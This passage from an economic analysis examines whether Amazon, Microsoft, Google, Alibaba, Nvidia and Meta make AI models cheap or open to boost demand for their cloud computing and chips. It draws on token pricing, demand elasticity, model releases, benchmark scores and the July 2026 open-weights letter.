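The average price per token fell in 2026. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that firms were paying 41 percent less per token by September than in March. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average price on OpenRouter fell by 83 percent between early January and mid-November.

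Part of this fall probably comes from customers choosing cheaper models rather than from sellers cutting prices. In November 2026, the marketplace OpenRouter had 129 price cuts and 123 price rises, and 83 percent of its paid models kept the same price all month, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026). Yet EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price of paid tokens fell 39 percent that month, and that use of two low-cost models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, grew.

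This kind of switching can reduce the computing needed for each token. Hy4 Flash uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters at a time, so it needs far less computing per token than a model that uses hundreds of billions. A 79 percent rise in tokens may therefore mean a much smaller rise in computing.

### Lower prices, better models and new uses

OpenRouter's customers used 44 times as many paid tokens in mid-November 2026 as in early January and spent 7.6 times as much. EconoTimes also reports that OpenRouter's own measure of price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. If this measure only compares the growth in tokens with the fall in price, it overstates the effect of lower prices, because it includes growth that has other causes.

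At Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 1.11, which is already too high for the market as a whole, an 83 percent fall in price would have multiplied use by roughly seven. The remaining sixfold increase would have to come from better models, new uses and new customers on OpenRouter.

Growth figures alone don't show how a price change affects demand. Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, raised the price of access to its models by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and use grew by 400 percent, as Zhou Yixiao (2026) reported on the Chinese site Huxiu. Most likely, better models and new uses raised demand by more than the higher price reduced it. Zhipu's managers similarly say that a capable enough model lets its developer charge more.

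Use has also grown where customers don't pay by the token. Among firms that already subscribed to ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025, the number of tokens OpenAI's models generated roughly quadrupled by March 2026, according to OpenAI figures that Peterson cites. Cheaper tokens probably don't explain this growth, but the figures don't show how much of it came from better models and how much from new uses.

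Agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and use tokens at each one, are probably the most important new use. Programming, where agents are common, made up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. But the growth from agents is hard to separate from the effect of price, because some agents are worth running only when tokens are cheap. An agent that writes 5 million tokens costs $15 to run on Amazon's Ergo. At ten times the price it would cost $150, too much for many tasks. Some of the growth from new uses is therefore a delayed response to lower prices, which is the best argument that the long-run elasticity is above one.

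Recent spending figures support that view less. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most are slowing their spending the most, because cheap models can do much of their work. On OpenRouter, paid tokens rose 39 percent in the four weeks to mid-November while spending hardly changed.

Researchers have measured how far prices have fallen, how much token use has grown on some platforms, and how usage responds to price in the short run among hosts of the same open model. They have not measured how much total use rises over a year or more when prices fall, or how much extra computing the additional tokens need. People who say cheaper models increase sales of computing are assuming both effects are large.

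### When data centres are full

If a cloud provider has no spare computing capacity, a cheap model can let it charge more for computing but not sell more of it, as in the fixed-capacity case of the worked example.

Computing does seem scarce in late 2026. EconoTimes reports that in November, rents rose 4.4 percent for Nvidia's A100 chips, 6.7 percent for the newer H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200, the newest of the three. Smaller providers charge these rents, so the increases are only indirect evidence about Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

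Phillips thinks rising chip rents and falling token prices are bad for the AI industry, because its costs are going up while its prices go down. The combination is better for a cloud provider that owns the chips, and the commoditize argument predicts it when capacity is tight. But rents could also have risen because developers need the same chips to train new models, or because opposition to new data centres is limiting supply.

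DeepSeek's prices also suggest that capacity is tight. On 13 August 2026, the company released new V4-Pro weights that anyone could host and raised its own price for output in busy hours from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27. Charging more at busy times makes sense for a company that runs short of computing then. The free weights did not keep DeepSeek's own service cheap, and Zhou notes that the higher price left other hosts more room to profit.

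Long contracts also weaken the link between token use and a cloud's income. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade (Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion). About 80 percent of the obligations in the Reuters report either can't be canceled or must be paid however much computing Anthropic uses. Its suppliers therefore earn most of that money whether or not cheaper models bring in more customers, provided Anthropic can pay. Anthropic has to fill the capacity at prices that cover its costs, but many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts.

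Cloud companies are spending heavily on new data centres, so the shortage may ease. If it does, they will find it harder to profit from cheap models by charging more for computing, and will depend more on customers using enough extra computing to fill the new machines.

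## What have Amazon, Microsoft and Google done to make models cheap or open?

Amazon has released a large model that anyone can download. Microsoft has mostly sold cheap models of its own while keeping control of the weights. Google gives away small models and charges for its best ones. All three also sell access to open models that other companies trained.

Cloud providers can make models cheap or open in four ways, which differ in training costs and in control over the model. A company that releases a model's weights pays to train it and then lets other people run it wherever they like. Hosting another company's open model requires no training. A cheap closed model costs as much to train as an equally good open one, but its developer decides who may sell it. Any host can also cut the price of any model it sells, open or closed.

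### Amazon

Amazon announced Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, its annual conference for cloud customers. Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo was the first Amazon had built from scratch, according to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*. Amazon's earlier Nova models, introduced in December 2024, were closed, and customers used them through Bedrock. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, told Fried that Ergo came from a new "production line" for models, which Amazon had started building about eleven months earlier, and Amazon expects to make more models.

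Like Tencent's Hy4 Flash, Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing by using only some of its parameters for each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. Running it still requires enough memory to hold all 1.1 trillion, which takes a server with several AI chips. Most businesses don't own such a server, so many that want the free model will probably rent one.

Amazon would like customers to run Ergo on its own machines. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. A faster version, Ergo Turbo, adds a second chip that only generates output, and Amazon says it reaches 2,200 tokens a second. Millward reported that Turbo is in limited preview and has no public price yet. Customers who run the weights on other hardware don't get this speed. But Amazon also supplies ready-made software packages for running Ergo elsewhere, and it plans to offer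 the faster chips for other companies' models too.

The licence lets organisations run, modify and redistribute Ergo and build it into commercial products without a fee, provided they follow its terms and an acceptable-use policy.

Amazon's executives attributed the release to customer demand. Wood saw a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American company, since many of the best open models are Chinese. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models and chips, said customers worried about security, regulation and whether supply would continue.

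Amazon published test scores for Ergo, seven other open models and five closed ones. The table shows results from five of the tests and includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as the strongest open competitor. GPT-5.5 belongs to the previous generation of closed models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra belong to the current one.

| Test | Subject | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
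|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Programming | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |
| AI SWE | Amazon's own programming tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |

Ergo came first or second among the open models on all seven programming tests that Amazon reported. DeSantis told the conference that it was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close to them. That description is fair for DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, where Ergo slightly outscored both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Ergo scored about half as much as they did on FrontierSWE v2 and about a third as much on the science test. His other claim, that Ergo beats the best models of a few months ago,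 is better supported, at least against GPT-5.5.

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, although the AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent public leaderboard. Amazon considers AI SWE its most objective test because it kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data. But Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, and outsiders can't repeat the test. On GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, Ergo placed sixth of the eight open models, although less than three points separated the top six.

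Ergo costs $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, a low price that DeSantis said was not a promotion. But it is only slightly cheaper to use than its main open competitor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon found that an average task on AI SWE cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi. The difference in speed was larger, with Ergo taking 14.3 minutes and Kimi 21.7.

Amazon was selling other companies' open models well before it had a large one of its own. In August 2025 it began offering two new open-weight models from OpenAI, the first OpenAI models on AWS. They were also OpenAI's first open-weight releases in more than five years, according to Jain's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*. Demand for open models has since grown quickly outside OpenRouter as well. Millward cites figures from Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, showing that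 open models' share of the tokens on one of its services rose from 7.3 percent in July 2026 to 30.9 percent in November. Customers were therefore already moving to open models when Ergo arrived.

### Microsoft

On 17 November 2026, two weeks before Ergo, Microsoft announced seven models at its Ignite conference under the brand name MAI (Microsoft AI). According to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026), they include models for programming, computer security, images, live conversation and automated decisions. Microsoft also makes its own inference chip, Maia 200.

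According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), the company built the new models because customers' spending on tokens is rising so fast that they want models cheap enough to keep agents working around the clock. Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2, the larger of two programming models, reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price. It also claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a security model, outperforms GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

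The comparison for MAI Code 2 uses the average cost of completing a programming task. *微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026), an article for the Chinese site DoNews, puts this at $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* notes that Microsoft calculated its own cost at a temporary half-price rate. That rate is $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. It lasts until 17 May 2027 and then doubles to $1 and $5, according to *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026).

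At full price, the same task would cost about $0.62. If competitors' prices stayed the same, that would be roughly 10 percent of the cost of Opus 5.5, but 81 percent of the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol. The discount matters even more for the smaller model, MAI Code 2 Flash. Microsoft puts its half-price rate at 65 percent of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At full price, Flash would cost about 30 percent more per task than Luna, although it scored higher in Microsoft's tests, at 61.0 percent against 55.1.

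The quality claim for MAI Code 2 is based on an average over four tests. According to the scores Aleinikov lists, it beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE 1.1 (73.2 percent to 69.0) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (84.6 to 78.7), but lost on FrontierCode v1.1 (52.0 to 56.0) and, by a wider margin, on SWE-Atlas (43.1 to 57.5). Microsoft ran all the tests itself, and says the model is not yet tuned for very long agent tasks or scientific research. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) presents both models as tools for everyday business programming. They are substitutes for the best closed models on routine work, which may be most of what a company's programmers ask for, but much less so on the hardest work.

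Microsoft does not appear to have publicly released the weights of any of the seven models. Aleinikov mentions an offer for businesses called "MAI Licensed Weights", which apparently lets large customers obtain a model's weights under a commercial agreement. Such a model is still closed, because Microsoft controls who runs it. Microsoft's research division has released a family of small open-weight models called Phi, but the company's main commercial models have stayed closed. One example is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with roughly a trillion parameters, which Microsoft introduced in June 2026 at a starting price of $2 and $8 per million tokens, according to IntuitionLabs.

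Microsoft keeps these models closed but does not restrict them to its own cloud. DataNorth's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash* reports that Microsoft planned to offer MAI-Thinking-1 through outside hosts, including Fireworks AI and Baseten. Microsoft has also promised MAI Code 2 to OpenRouter and several other services. The model is already part of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, which customers pay for by subscription. Cheaper models can therefore help Microsoft's applications business as well as its cloud.

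At least one of the seven models, MAI Decision 1.1, is built on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, according to 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. MAI Decision 1.1 makes automated decisions inside business software, and more than 4,000 businesses were already using it. If the report is right, Microsoft took a model that a rival cloud provider had trained and given away, adapted it, and sold the result to its own customers. This is the risk described earlier, that a company that pays to train an open model shares the benefit with its competitors.

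Microsoft has also cut the price of MAI-Code-1-Flash, its small programming model. At launch in June 2026, the model cost $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, according to CloudPrice. The Polish site CentrumXP reports that Microsoft replaced it with version 1.1 in August and lowered the price by three quarters. If the cut applied equally to both rates, the new prices were about $0.19 and $1.13.

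CentrumXP also reports that the new version used 25 percent fewer resources. That alone would justify a price cut of about 25 percent, so efficiency probably explains only part of this one. Microsoft may have accepted a lower margin on the model, or its computing may have become cheaper for other reasons.

Microsoft sells other companies' open models through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models for businesses, but it doesn't always run them. For example, Microsoft's *FW Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* offers Gemma 4 26B through Fireworks AI, whose inference service does the computing, with a warning in the terms that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. Microsoft keeps the customer and can offer a wider choice of models, but it may sell less of its own computing than if it ran the model itself. The number of open models in a cloud provider's catalogue is therefore only a rough guide to how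 much computing the provider sells through them.

### Google

Google's Gemini models, which include its most capable ones, are closed. It releases much smaller open models under a separate brand, Gemma.

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. According to Microsoft's description for Foundry customers, it grew out of the same research as Gemini 3, a closed model. The two smallest versions are meant for devices such as phones. The larger ones have about 26 billion and 31 billion parameters, so Ergo is about 35 times the size of the largest. All versions accept text, images and video, and the two smallest also accept sound.

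Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which restricted how people could use them. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone, including a competing cloud provider, use, change and sell the work. Microsoft released three MAI models on the same day, as Thurrott's *Microsoft and Google Launch New AI Models* reported, but offered them only on its own platforms.

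Google's open models are well behind its closed ones. By November 2026 Google was selling Gemini 4, but the open Gemma 4 draws on research from the previous generation, Gemini 3. Amazon left Gemma out of its comparison of Ergo with seven other open models, probably because Gemma is too small to compete with them on difficult programming. Customers who want Google's best model have to pay for Gemini. Aleinikov puts the price of one version, Gemini 4 Neon, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

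The programmer from the first section, who gives a model 100,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 back, would pay 45 cents with Gemini 4 Neon and 13 cents with Ergo. MAI Code 2 would cost 7.5 cents at the discounted price and 15 cents from May 2027. MAI Code 2, a closed model, is therefore the cheapest of the three for now, but Ergo, an open one, will be the cheapest once the discount ends. These figures hold only if each model uses the same number of tokens for the job, which is rarely true because some models write far more than others before they reach an answer.

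Gemma's size also affects what Google can earn from it. A business that runs Ergo will usually need a data centre, whether Amazon's or somebody else's. The smallest Gemma models run on a phone and the others can run on a good desktop computer, so none of them requires cloud computing. Google sells no computing when someone runs Gemma on a phone, though it might still benefit if developers who start with Gemma later move to Gemini or Google's cloud.

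Google sells cheaper closed models under the name Flash. In October 2024, it also cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than half for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its cloud offers other developers' models too, including closed ones such as Anthropic's Claude and open ones such as Meta's Llama.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The three companies have also taken a public position on open models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. According to *Open letters about AI development*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Microsoft guided the letter's preparation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on the social network X.

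Four days earlier, news reports had described a renewed push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. That same week a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of building its open model Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable 5. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026).

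The letter argues on economic grounds that businesses should pay for the most advanced models only when a problem needs them and use efficient, specialised ones for everything else. It says open weights would let businesses do this without training a model from scratch, keep customers from depending on a single provider, and create competition that "drives down costs".

The signatories also hoped for competition beyond models, writing that open weights create rivalry "across cloud chips, applications, and services" as well as among model developers. A company that wanted only its complements to become cheap would have no reason to want more competition in its own business. But the public letter does not commit the signatories to anything, and companies that sell computing, chips and applications all had to agree on its wording.

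On safety, the letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. It answers that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It adds that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards, as they do with open-source software. The comparison is convincing for finding flaws but less so for fixing them, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep using the old copy.

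The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. It asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing and to pay for shared training data and testing tools.

Microsoft was the only hyperscaler among the original 25, and it sells OpenAI's closed models to its cloud customers. Tom's Hardware was therefore wrong to say that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable available), but the leading developers of such models had stayed away. The Next Web saw the absence of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as a split in the industry, since all three would gain from a ban on Chinese open models.

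Within days, Google and OpenAI had also signed the letter, which reached 50 signatories on 26 July, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Amazon and Anthropic had not signed, and the article cites a suggestion by Forbes that Amazon held back because of its large investment in Anthropic. Amazon was on the list by 2 August, and by 3 August the total had passed 270. Microsoft's copy of the letter from 3 August includes many smaller sellers of computing, such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and DigitalOcean. Anthropic, Oracle and Alibaba are missing, though Alibaba's absence is unsurprising because the letter is about American leadership.

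Signing did not reliably predict what the companies did next. Microsoft led the effort but kept its November models closed. Amazon signed late, and four months after signing it released a far larger open model than Google's or any of Microsoft's.

### The four acts by company

The table covers the main examples up to early December 2026. Prices are per million tokens read and written.

| Act | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
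|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing weights | Ergo, 1.1 trillion parameters (December 2026) | Small Phi models; businesses can license MAI weights | Gemma 4, up to 31 billion parameters (April 2026) |
| Hosting others' open models | More than 100 on Bedrock, including OpenAI's | Foundry catalogue, including Gemma 4, which Fireworks AI runs | Models from Meta and others on Google Cloud |
| Selling cheap closed models | Nova (since December 2024) | MAI Code 2, at $0.50 and $2.50 until May 2027, then $1 and $5 | Gemini Flash models |
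| Cutting prices | Ergo started at a low price, $1 and $3, with no cut since | Three quarters off its small programming model (August 2026) | More than half off Gemini 1.5 Pro (October 2024) |

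## Do Alibaba, Nvidia and Meta behave as the argument predicts?

Nvidia fits the argument best. Alibaba's chairman has given much the same reason for the company's open models as Spolsky would, but Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed in November 2026. Meta gave away its best models when it wasn't selling access to any, and now it keeps its best one private.

These companies make a useful test because they sell different things. Nvidia sells chips, which people usually need to run a free model, wherever they run it. Alibaba rents out computing, but anyone who downloads its models can rent from a competitor instead. Meta earns its money from advertising and has no cloud customers to gain. If the argument is right, Nvidia has the strongest reason to support free models and Meta has the weakest.

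### Alibaba

Alibaba owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and runs China's largest AI cloud. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites an estimate that the company had 38.1 percent of China's AI cloud market in 2025. The argument predicts that such a company will give away good models and charge for the computing.

Alibaba behaves as the argument predicts, according to its chairman, Joe Tsai, who spoke at a conference in Dubai in February 2026. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) reports him saying that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, whereas companies like Alibaba and Google can earn it from other products. He said that Alibaba's Qwen models are open and that the company makes money because people train and run models on its cloud.

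Alibaba released its first Qwen model in August 2023 and said in April 2025 that all its new Qwen3 models were open source (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Chief executive Eddie Wu told investors on that call that a thriving open-source ecosystem increases demand for Alibaba's cloud. Fortune (2026) adds that the cloud business helps Qwen in return by bringing the models to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa whom many competitors can't reach.

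Alibaba has also cut prices. In May 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens read, far less than larger companies charged. Nine days later ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also runs a cloud, announced a price of 0.8 yuan for its main model. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu made two of its smaller models free the same day, and Tencent made one free the next day.

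Most of the companies in this price war had clouds, so they could hope to earn back the lost income by selling computing and other services. But DeepSeek, which started the price war, had no cloud. Alibaba had also cut the prices of more than 100 cloud products that February, by as much as 55 percent. A company that wanted cheap models so that it could profit from computing would not also cut the price of computing. The Chinese clouds seem to have been competing with each other for customers, as in the competitive case of the worked example, where customers keep all the savings.

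In August 2026, Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, told investors that the cloud division's profit margin had risen to 12 percent, partly because computing capacity was scarce and Alibaba could charge more for AI products. This resembles the fixed-capacity case in the worked example.

Alibaba's cloud revenue growth has accelerated. Year-on-year growth was 18 percent in the March quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud Q4 growth strong as Qwen, AI workloads extend reach*. It was 34 percent in the September quarter of 2025, as Alibaba reported, and 45 percent in the June quarter of 2026. It reached 53 percent in the September quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

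These figures don't show how much of the growth came from Qwen. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so demand for AI computing was rising quickly everywhere. Alibaba also earns money when customers choose someone else's model. Its cloud runs Moonshot's Kimi K3, and according to StatementDog's summary of the August call, management said it makes about the same gross margin on outside models as on its own. That supports the argument, because a company that profits equally from any model should want them all to get cheaper. But it also raises the Chicago economists' objection, since it is unclear why Alibaba would pay to develop Qwen if Moonshot and DeepSeek already supply good open models.

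Developing Qwen is expensive. In the June quarter of 2026, the division that includes Alibaba's model laboratories and AI applications lost 13.9 billion yuan, while the cloud division made an adjusted profit of 5.6 billion. The loss was 10.6 billion larger than a year earlier, and the cloud profit was 3.2 billion larger. Even if Qwen had caused the entire increase in cloud profit, that increase would have covered less than a third of the extra loss.

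This comparison makes Qwen look somewhat worse than it should, since the loss includes marketing for a consumer app, and a model can bring in cloud customers for years after Alibaba trains it. But the increase in cloud profit is still far less than Alibaba's spending on AI.

### Why Alibaba closed its flagship

On 3 August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and published its weights the following week, as promised. It cost overseas customers $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Its successor, Qwen4-Max, arrived on 16 November. It is the same size, but Alibaba kept the weights closed and charged a quarter less, at $1.50 and $4.50 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

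Alibaba made its models cheap, as the "commoditize your complement" argument predicts, but the argument does not always favour making models open. A cheap closed model can be the better complement for a cloud provider. If Alibaba sells one through its own service, every customer uses computing that Alibaba supplies. If it publishes the weights instead, other clouds can run the model and sell the computing, unless the licence forbids it.

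Alibaba also expects to earn more from models than it used to. In March 2026 management said selling access to models would become the cloud division's largest source of revenue, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Open weights could help competitors take some of that business.

The evidence that Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max because it had caught up with the best American models is mixed. On DeepSWE v1.1, a programming test, Alibaba reported 75.7 for Qwen4-Max and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Microsoft, testing its own models the same month, reported 69.0 for Opus 5.5 on that test. The two companies' scores for Opus 5.5 differ by 5.2 points, which is more than Qwen4-Max's 1.5-point lead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a model carry out tasks by typing commands, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi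 K3.1 at 67.2.

Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, as well as Qwen4-Max later, although Stan describes the weights of earlier Qwen flagships as open. Qwen3-Max was still closed when Tsai described Qwen as open in Dubai. Alibaba usually publishes good smaller models and decides case by case whether to publish the largest. It has promised smaller Qwen4 models too, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026).

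Qwen4-Max may also use less computing per task. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The lower token price explains only part of the drop, and the rest implies that the new model uses about half as many tokens. If each token takes as much computing as before, customers would have to give Qwen4-Max about twice as many tasks for Alibaba to sell the same amount of computing.

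### Nvidia

Nvidia risks less by sharing a model than Alibaba does. If Alibaba gives one away, a competing cloud can host it and take the customers, but that cloud may well buy its chips from Nvidia. The argument therefore predicts that Nvidia will support free models wherever they run and help other companies build more of them.

Nvidia calls its own open models Nemotron. In December 2025 it announced Nemotron 3, a family of models in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra, with about 30 billion, 100 billion and 500 billion parameters respectively. It promised to publish its training software, methods and all the training data it had the right to redistribute, alongside the weights. It released 3 trillion tokens of new data with the announcement.

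Nvidia shares far more than Alibaba and Meta, which released Qwen and Llama without the training data. The difference makes sense. A company with only the weights can run or adapt a model, but one that also has the data and methods can train new models, which takes a great many chips. Nvidia benefits when more companies train models because it sells the chips, but an AI developer would face more competitors.

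In March 2026 Wired reported, citing a financial filing, that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. That is more than most AI developers could afford, but it is about one month of Nvidia's operating income at the rate of the October 2026 quarter. At its gross margin of about 75 percent, Nvidia would need roughly $7 billion of extra sales a year to cover the cost, an increase of 1.5 percent. The spending could be a good investment even if its effect on chip sales were too small for outsiders to notice.

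Nvidia's executives also give other reasons, saying that the company's engineers learn from building large models what future chips, storage and networks will need to do, and that open models help developers build on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia trained the larger Nemotron 3 models in a compact number format that its recent Blackwell chips process especially quickly. Other companies can copy the method, but they get the most from it on Nvidia's hardware. Amazon had a similar reason to make Ergo fast on its own Trainium chips.

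Nvidia also has the defensive motive that Branwen described. The large cloud companies that buy most of its data-centre products also design their own AI chips. If a few such companies controlled the best models, they could move much of the world's AI work off Nvidia's chips. Many smaller developers and hosts would each have less bargaining power and find it harder to design a replacement.

Free models help with this only if people run them on Nvidia's chips, and they can often use other chips instead. Alibaba runs Qwen3.8-Max on its own Zhenwu chips and told investors in November 2026 that it was training the next Qwen on chips it designed, as Global Times reported. A popular open model developed for another company's chips could therefore weaken Nvidia. This gives Nvidia a reason to pay for Nemotron even though Chinese developers already give away strong models.

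Cheap models could also hurt Nvidia by needing fewer chips. Nvidia said when it announced Nemotron 3 Nano that the model produced tokens four times as fast as its predecessor and used up to 60 percent fewer of them for reasoning. With the full 60 percent reduction, a task that consists almost entirely of reasoning would need about a tenth as much processor time. Customers would then have to run about ten times as many tasks to keep Nvidia's chips equally busy, which is the kind of growth in use that Jevons expected greater efficiency to bring.

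Investors have worried before that efficient models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained reasoning model, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. But its quarterly revenue almost tripled, from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended that month to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending October 2026. Efficient models clearly didn't reduce total demand for chips over this period, but they may not have increased it either, since developers were also buying chips to train much larger models.

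Nvidia's failure to do more is harder to explain with this argument. Nvidia could easily afford to train a free model as good as the best closed ones, which would take income away from the companies above it in the stack. But its largest Nemotron 3 model has about half as many parameters as Ergo and a fifth as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Nvidia may hold back because the developers of closed models are among its most important customers, so it profits from their models too and has little to gain from driving them out of business. In November 2025, it also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in one of them, Anthropic.

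### Meta

Meta's case is different because an AI model is not an obvious complement to advertising. Meta uses models to choose which posts and ads people see, to help advertisers write ads and to run an assistant. That makes a model more like an input to Meta's products, and Meta doesn't have to give its own models away just because it wants cheap inputs.

When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the decision in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His main economic argument was that Meta didn't sell access to models, so releasing Llama wouldn't reduce its revenue as it would for a company that did. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. Meta had already published its designs for servers and data centres, and he said the company had saved billions of dollars when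 suppliers adopted them.

He also gave a defensive reason. Meta's apps run on Apple's phones, and he complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build. He did not want Meta to depend on another company in the same way for AI. This reason is close to Branwen's version of the argument.

In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg also said that releasing the model openly would be a harder decision if it became more of the product itself, because Meta would then be commoditizing itself.

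In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. The company later added the Meta Model API, which lets developers use its models, and Muse Code, a programming assistant. By then the main condition in Zuckerberg's letter no longer held, because Meta was offering models as products.

On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta already had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

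Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the release as a way for people to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home on two Apple desktop computers. Developers can also use the model through hosts such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, or download it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies can profit from the model without having paid to train it. Meta can't earn back the training cost by selling computing, but it may charge some developers, since its licence lets only "many" of them use the model for free.

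Rising training costs are a weak explanation by themselves for why Meta went from giving away its best model to giving away its second best. Higher costs could make Meta want a return, but keeping a model closed recovers money only if Meta can earn something from it that an open release would take away.

Better open models from competitors explain more of Meta's behavior. Llama 3.1 was the leading open model when Meta released it, and Meta could hope that developers would build their tools around it. Since then, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi have given developers many other choices. These models give Meta some protection against a powerful supplier even if it releases nothing, so releasing another open model is worth less to it. But as Zuckerberg had argued in his letter, publishing a model also gives away little when competitors have similar ones. These two effects could explain why Meta closed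 its models in April but felt able to publish an older one in October.

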